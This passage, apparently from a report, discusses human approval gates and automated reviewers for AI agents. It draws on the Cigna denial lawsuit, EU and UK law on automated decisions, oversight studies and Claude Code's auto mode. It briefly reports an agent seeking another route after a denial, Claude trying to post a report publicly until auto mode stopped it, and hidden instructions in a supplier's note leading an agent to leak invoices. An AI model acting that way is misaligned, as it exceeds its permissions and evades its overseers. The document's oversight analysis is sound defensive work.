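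Several of the causes seem to have been present at once. The doctors handled enormous numbers of similar cases, and the software had already proposed an answer. Former Cigna doctors said that the claims lacked basic information about the patient. The medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. Feedback was also poor, because Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

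Cigna rejects this account. In a July 2023 statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software for speeding up payments to doctors, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In its fuller reply, Cigna says it uses the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that 94% of the claims that go through it are paid automatically. It says the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that a doctor's office can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit a denied claim. Cigna also says that savings go to its clients and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

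Some of this is fair. PxDx matched codes against a list, so the case is evidence about human sign-off, not about AI agents. If the list was right, many of the denials may also have been right, and the former executive told ProPublica that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. But the 94% covers claims that the software paid without a doctor, so it doesn't show what the doctors did with the other 6%, the only claims that reached them.

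Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers call the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate and argue that it would not support the patients' claims anyway. They say medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary, but again denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

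The patients have had mixed results so far. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six original plaintiffs, so those three could not sue over its use. Judge Dale Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, but he let other plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News quotes his view that treating a decision as a medical director's merely because one "pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. At that stage he had to accept the patients' allegations as true, so he made no finding about what the doctors actually did.

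Another plaintiff left the case in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Hoff reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) that the patients asked the court on 30 October to let them represent 3 million people. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives Cigna until January 2027 to oppose the request, and the court has scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether Cigna's process was lawful.

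### When the law does not count an approval

The Cigna judge had to interpret the wording of a particular insurance plan. The more general question under European data protection law is whether a person really took part in the decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the article just by having an employee click "approve". Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies what the software produces without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

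Courts have questioned whether human review is more than a formality. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers whom its systems suspected of fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their role had been much more than symbolic. In December that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Having an employee formally make the final decision does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

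Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

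Neither law sets a minimum review time or a required catch rate. A doctor who could see only a list of codes and signed 50 denials in 10 seconds would very probably fail both tests, because they could not have considered any individual patient. An approver at the travel company who can see the booking, is allowed to refuse it, and sometimes does is much more likely to pass. It is harder to judge someone who has the time, information and authority to disagree but approves everything out of habit. The guidelines emphasize actual influence, which suggests that such approvals would not count, but they might look just like careful ones in a company's records.

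A decision that fails the test may still be lawful, but the rules for automated decisions apply to it. In the EU, the decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The UK now allows most automated decisions if the company provides similar safeguards and tells people about the decision. Both the EU and the UK have stricter rules for sensitive information such as health data, and these would apply to a European insurer that copied the process described by Cigna's former employees.

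These rules don't cover most of what the travel company's agent does, because telling a passenger when a flight leaves, quoting an ordinary price or refunding £104 has no legal or similarly significant effect. The clearest examples of decisions they do cover are refusing someone credit and rejecting a job application. The EU guidelines also list cancelling a contract as a legal effect, and suggest that personalised prices could qualify if they are so high that they effectively shut someone out.

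The travel company would therefore have to be careful if its agent decided who may pay in instalments, or cancelled bookings because it suspected fraud. Refusing a refund is less clear. A £36 refund is probably not significant enough, but a family that has paid £6,000 for a cancelled holiday could reasonably argue otherwise. If an employee clicks "approve" in such cases without reading, a customer may have been wronged, and the law treats the decision as if no employee had been involved.

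## Which actions should wait for a person, and how can the gate be tested?

An approver who has stopped reading protects nobody, so a company should save approval for actions where a check is likely to prevent more loss than it costs. As a rough rule, an approval gate pays when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, L is the loss the company could not recover, d is the approver's catch rate, and c is the cost of one review, including the delay.

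Suppose 2% of the travel company's $500 refunds are wrong, a wrong refund loses the full $500, and each review costs $1.50. Without a gate, errors cost an average of $10 per refund. An approver who catches half of them saves $5.00 per refund, or $3.50 after the cost of the review. If she catches only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's coding study did, she saves $1.36, which is less than the review costs, so the company would lose less by paying the refunds unchecked. The review breaks even at a catch rate of 15%.

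The smallest refund worth checking is c divided by p × d. This comes to $150 for the approver who catches half the errors and about $550 for the one who catches 13.6%. A company whose approvers rarely check should therefore ask them to approve only larger refunds. Removing approval from the smaller refunds doesn't make them safer, but the company can spend the money it saves on a control that works better.

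A large potential loss can justify a gate even when the approver misses most errors. If one in 200 transfers to new suppliers is wrong and each wrong transfer loses $5,000, an approver who catches 13.6% of the wrong ones still saves an average of $3.40 per transfer.

### What the rule leaves out

Approvers also reject correct actions. Suppose the approver who catches half the errors also rejects 5% of the correct refunds, and each of these rejections costs $40 in staff time and lost business. They add $1.96 to the average cost of a review and cut the company's gain per review from $3.50 to $1.54. If she rejects 10%, the company loses 42 cents per review.

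The rule treats each action separately, although agents tend to repeat their mistakes. If the agent has misread a fare rule, the approver who catches the first wrong refund can prevent the next 59, but only if she reports the mistake and somebody fixes the agent.

Money is also a poor measure of some harms, such as missing a funeral because of a wrong message. L depends on whose losses the company counts. A wrongful refusal costs the company nothing at first, so L should include the customer's loss too. A few actions, such as refusing a refund after a death, should wait for a person regardless of the calculated result.

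Nobody knows p until someone has checked a sample of the agent's work, so a new agent should start with more approvals than the company expects to keep. The company should restore some of those approvals when the model or the fare rules change.

### How many requests can one approver check?

Suppose an approver has six hours a day for reviews. She has nine minutes for each request if there are 40 a day, but only 54 seconds if there are 400. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can do 120 a day, and her catch rate has to fall at some point above that number.

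Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a coding agent. Software gives each proposed action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run, and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th request and a 20% chance from the 65th.

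Turan ran the model on 125 deliberately difficult actions, 83 of which were dangerous:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was always worse than the best setting, because harmless requests used up attention that the dangerous ones needed. Turan says that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has yet fitted the fatigue curve to real people. Fresh reviewers also never make mistakes in the model, which is optimistic, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

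The results do not support asking for approval very rarely, either. Even with a reviewer capacity of 10, the best setting sent 80 of the 125 actions for review. The software was bad at recognising harmless actions, two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, and in the model even an exhausted reviewer catches some dangerous ones. The travel company's agent is right 98% of the time, so the company should gain more from not sending harmless actions for review, provided it can identify them.

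That may be hard for messages. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. As the pragmatic reviewer, it considered 87 safe, but as the cautious one, only 45. If people disagree as much about what would mislead a customer, the company must decide what counts as a mistake before it can measure p or d. Turan limits the analysis to subjective judgements of this kind. Most refunds are closer to bank fraud, where the truth eventually comes out and a company can measure the person and the software against it and use whichever is better.

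There is also some evidence from people, and it is less encouraging about asking for fewer approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to review all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the ones that went too far. In another group, an AI model let eight actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the person. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

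So people who received fewer requests did not check them any better. But 18 requests in about ten minutes are unlikely to exhaust anyone, and some participants may have liked what the agent proposed. Most participants, for example, approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

### What better evidence on the screen is worth

An approver with nine minutes per request still needs something to check. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who each approved or denied 12 actions by an agent. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. The volunteers saw one of four screens:

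| Screen | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

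Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the facts. Linking the facts may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

The expected-loss rule gives a rough estimate of the best screen's value. For the $500 refund, raising the catch rate from 45% to 76% would save another $3.08, while the extra 17 seconds would cost about 14 cents for an employee paid $30 an hour. But people using the best screen also rejected 17 of 120 good actions, compared with 10 for those who saw the short description. If that difference is real, the best screen would lose money compared with the short description once a wrongly rejected refund costs more than about $50.

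Half of the actions the volunteers saw were bad, so they had reason to be suspicious. An approver who sees one error in 50 requests will probably catch a smaller share of errors with any of these screens.

### Ways to ask less often

A company can reduce the number of requests in several ways, and each lets through a different kind of mistake:

| Method | Example at the travel company | What can get past it |
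|---|---|---|
| Amount limit | Only refunds above $150 wait | Many small errors |
| Daily total | Every refund waits once the day's total reaches $2,000 | Errors made before then |
| Delayed sending | Messages leave after 15 minutes unless someone stops them | Anything nobody looks at in time |
| Sampling afterwards | An employee reads 15 of the day's 300 messages | The mistake itself, which has already reached the customer |
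| Plan approval | One decision covers a cancellation, a refund and an email | A later step that turns out differently |
| Automated reviewer | An AI model passes routine actions and sends others to a person | Mistakes that look routine |

An amount limit is the easiest to write, but it also needs a daily total. If the agent paid 60 wrong refunds of $149 in a day, the company would lose $8,940 without anyone seeing a request. With a daily total of $2,000, the software would hold the fourteenth refund. Each booking and each customer also needs a total, because a customer who discovers the limit can ask for four refunds of $140. After a storm, genuine refunds may reach the daily total by mid-morning. The head of customer operations should be able to raise it for the day, so the desk doesn't have to click through hundreds of requests.

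Information can add up in the same way as small payments. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user allowed both the tool and the recipient, so someone who saw only this last step would probably approve it. The travel company's agent could make a similar mistake by sending a hotel a passenger list that includes passport numbers.

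Delayed sending lowers L instead of raising d. Nobody outside the company has relied on a message before it is sent, so cancelling it costs almost nothing. Holding refunds until the evening would also let the company compare all 60, which is the easiest way to notice that each is $36 too high. But a delay is useful only if a person or program checks the queue, and it is unsuitable for urgent messages, such as telling a passenger that their gate has just changed.

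Sampling finds common mistakes faster than rare ones. If one message in ten is wrong, an employee who reads 15 a day and recognises every error has a 79% chance of finding at least one on the first day. If one in 100 is wrong, the chance is 14% on the first day and reaches 78% after about ten days. The company must be able to tolerate the errors that customers receive in the meantime.

Plan approval replaces many small decisions with one that is easier to understand, and users of Claude Code push back on plans far more often than on single commands. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied where in a long task an agent should stop. They modelled the trade-off between the time people spend confirming steps and the time they would lose by finding a mistake later and redoing the work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred checks during the task to a single check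 at the end, and participants finished about 14% faster with the checks during the task. In an earlier interview, one person said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

Zhou and colleagues minimised time and assumed that people could correct a mistake and redo the steps after it. That assumption is reasonable for a draft itinerary, but a company can't redo a payment. Their method could help decide when to show a customer the itinerary, but the purchase would still need its own approval gate.

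Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present it all for review. The travel company could group the day's refunds by fare rule, so that one unusual amount stands out among ten similar cases. Former Cigna employees, by contrast, described batches of unrelated denials.

People can also set rules for their own agents in advance. In a third group in Yan's study, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the requests that went beyond the task. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of the seven unrequested actions, a smaller share than either of the other groups. Yan recruited some of the participants later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.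 Still, an "ask" rule requires a person's attention for every request, while a firm limit, such as never buying extras, settles the question in advance.

### How an automated reviewer hands over to a person

In Claude Code's auto mode, the automated reviewer blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The reviewer should never approve some actions, such as sending passwords to an outside site. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or do it personally.

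Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans in August 2026, and began extending that default to most Claude apps on those plans in late October. Claude must still ask before every action on certain websites, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*.

Counting blocked actions is a good way to notice that the agent is stuck, but a company also needs to find the cases that are hard to judge. If the reviewer mistakes an unusual refund for an ordinary one, the refund goes out without any person hearing about it. For payments, it would be better if the reviewer could also answer "I can't tell".

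The monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built does this. In a test with 120 bad actions and 120 good ones, it flagged 107 of the bad ones, wrongly passed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. Among the good ones, it flagged five and returned "unknown" for two. If a company blocked the flagged actions and asked a person only about the unknown ones, that person would review eight of the 240 actions. Hossain and colleagues suggest telling the person exactly which evidence is missing.

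Catching bad actions depends heavily on good records. The software flagged 69 of 80 bad actions that could be recognised only from earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps. A reviewer who sees each refund alone would have the same trouble noticing a fourth refund on the same booking.

### Should a model approve payments and customer messages?

An automated reviewer can read all 300 of the travel company's daily messages without getting tired. In Anthropic's study, an automated reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person. With the same split, the travel company's approver would get 40 requests a day instead of 400.

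Suppose the reviewer also flagged 89% of the agent's eight daily errors, or about seven. If it blocked them, it would stop all seven. If it passed them to a person who stopped 54%, as in Yan's study, that person's decisions would stop about four. An approver who read all 400 requests and caught 13.6% of the errors would stop about one. These catch rates come from coding and from a simulation, so they only illustrate how much could depend on what happens after the reviewer flags an error.

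The main argument against relying on such a reviewer is that a wrong refund does not look dangerous. Anyone who understands a command that deletes a database will find it suspicious, but a $140 refund looks just like a $104 one until somebody applies the fare rules. To catch the error, the reviewer would need those rules and the booking, and if it read them correctly, the company might as well have software calculate the refund.

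Anthropic's criteria also fit these actions badly, because nearly every payment or customer message is hard to reverse and has an effect outside the company. A reviewer that applied the criteria strictly would block most of the agent's ordinary work. To avoid that, the company would have to define which payments and messages are normal, and the reviewer would only be as good as that definition.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after someone denies a permission request. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it. If the travel company's reviewer blocks a refund, the agent might offer a voucher for the same wrong amount, so the reviewer has to check vouchers too.

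Anthropic commissioned a test with 72 attempts to trick agents through hidden instructions, including attempts at financial fraud, and each was repeated ten times. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the low success rate is mostly due to the models themselves rather than the checks.

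Even satisfied users of auto mode make an exception for messages to other people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes how three companies use it. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro reads the code reviews that Claude writes for him before they go to colleagues. Anthropic sells the product and chose the three companies, so they are not a representative sample, but they are probably unusually willing to let the agent act alone.

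For payments and messages, an automated reviewer therefore seems most useful as an additional check that can stop an action or refer it to a person. It could reasonably be the only check on a $15 refund or a message about departure times, but it would be a poor choice as the sole check on a new payee or a refusal, because the harm is larger and the agent and reviewer may share a misunderstanding.

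### Which of the travel company's actions should wait?

The company might divide the 400 daily actions, and its occasional published texts, like this:

| Action | Can run without approval | Waits for a person | Requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 messages | Flight times and other facts inserted by software | Refusals, complaints and statements of a general rule | 15 |
| 60 refunds | Up to $150, within the fare rules and the totals | Larger refunds, second refunds on a booking and exceptions | 12 |
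| 30 bookings | Ordinary trips that the customer has confirmed | Tight connections and expensive non-refundable trips | 6 |
| 10 quotes | The current price from the booking system | Discounts and negotiated prices | 2 |
| Published text | Nothing | Everything | Fewer than 1 |

The request counts are guesses that the company would have to replace with its own figures. They add up to about 35 a day, so the approver could spend about ten minutes on each request.

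IMDA also suggests unusual behaviour as a trigger for approval, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. The travel company could hold any refund that is twice the usual amount for that type of ticket, even if it is below $150.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the approval request whether an action can be undone. This would help the approver decide how much time to spend on each request. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday needs less attention than a non-refundable one at the same price.

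### Testing the gate

The software is the easiest part to test. An employee can submit a test refund, reject it, and see whether any money moves. The employee can then check what happens when nobody answers a request, or when the amount changes after approval. If even one refund goes out after a rejection, something is broken. Testing the people who approve requests takes longer, and every measure of their work can mislead.

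The override rate is easy to collect, and a fall during a shift may indicate fatigue. IMDA also recommends looking for approvers whose decisions differ a lot from everyone else's. But if four approvers reject 0.5% of requests, a fifth rejects 2%, and 2% of the requests are wrong, the fifth may be the only one reviewing them properly. The company has to look at what each person rejected before deciding who needs help.

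A company should be equally careful about removing a gate because reviewers always approve. Turan suggests adjusting the thresholds using records of what reviewers approve and block. But according to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company that treats them as proof of safety could remove a gate whose reviewers have stopped reading what they approve.

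Response time has similar problems. Nobody can compare a refund with the fare rules in one second, so an approval that fast shows that the approver didn't check them. A slow approval may only mean that the approver was away from the desk. Faster decisions aren't always worse, either. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with linked evidence took less time than those with a plain log and didn't approve more bad actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time rises as the agent's work gets more complicated. An approver who takes 40 seconds over both a simple refund and a six-flight itinerary is probably not reading the itinerary.

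Planted errors measure the catch rate more directly. The company inserts wrong proposals into the queue and counts how many the approver stops, while the software prevents any of them from running. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an approver who misses one could be given a break, moved to other work or retrained.

The result depends on which errors the company plants and how many. Almost anyone would notice a $5,000 refund on a $200 ticket, so a test made of such cases would overstate how well the approver catches errors. The company would do better to copy mistakes the agent has made, with new names and dates. If it added 20 wrong requests to a day with 400 real ones, of which eight were wrong, the share of errors would rise from 2% to almost 7%. The approver might then become more alert than she is on a normal day, which is good for customers but makes the test a poor measure of her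 usual performance.

Approvers should know that the company plants errors, but not when. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers can reuse the data for performance reviews, and that people learn to satisfy a measure once it becomes a target. Approvers whose bonuses depended on catching planted errors might reject every doubtful refund, even if customers complained. The company should therefore also plant some unusual but correct refunds and count how many the approvers wrongly reject.

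Rotation gives people a break from approving, and it keeps their skills up if they sometimes calculate refunds without the agent. It can also help show whether fatigue is the problem, because a tired approver's catch rate should recover after a change of task. But a new approver may reject more refunds because she doesn't know the fare rules, and the higher override rate would look like greater care. Someone who approves refunds only on Tuesdays is also less likely to notice that the agent has made the same mistake all week.

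Separating roles keeps the approver from benefiting when an action goes ahead. A salesperson paid per booking should not approve bookings, and the team that built the agent should not choose the planted errors. However, teams that are separate on the organisation chart can be less independent than they look. If both answer to a manager who cares only about the length of the queue, they may both be lenient for that reason.

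### How little a small test proves

Suppose an approver catches three of 20 planted errors, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 5% to 36%, a sevenfold range.

For the $500 refund, the gate breaks even at a catch rate of 15%. At 5%, the company would lose $1.00 on every refund it reviewed, and at 36% it would gain $2.10. The 20 planted errors are too few to show whether the gate is worth having.

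It can't rank its approvers either. If a colleague caught six of 20, her interval would be about 15% to 52%, which overlaps widely with the first. Even someone who caught all 20 might miss one error in six in the long run.

In a larger test where the approver caught 30 of 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to roughly 11% to 21%, but at two planted errors a day the test would take 100 working days. The company could finish sooner by combining the results of several approvers, but the combined result would describe the desk as a whole and would not show which approvers need help.

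The interval also accounts only for chance variation. If the planted refunds were easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes, the true catch rate could be below 5%.
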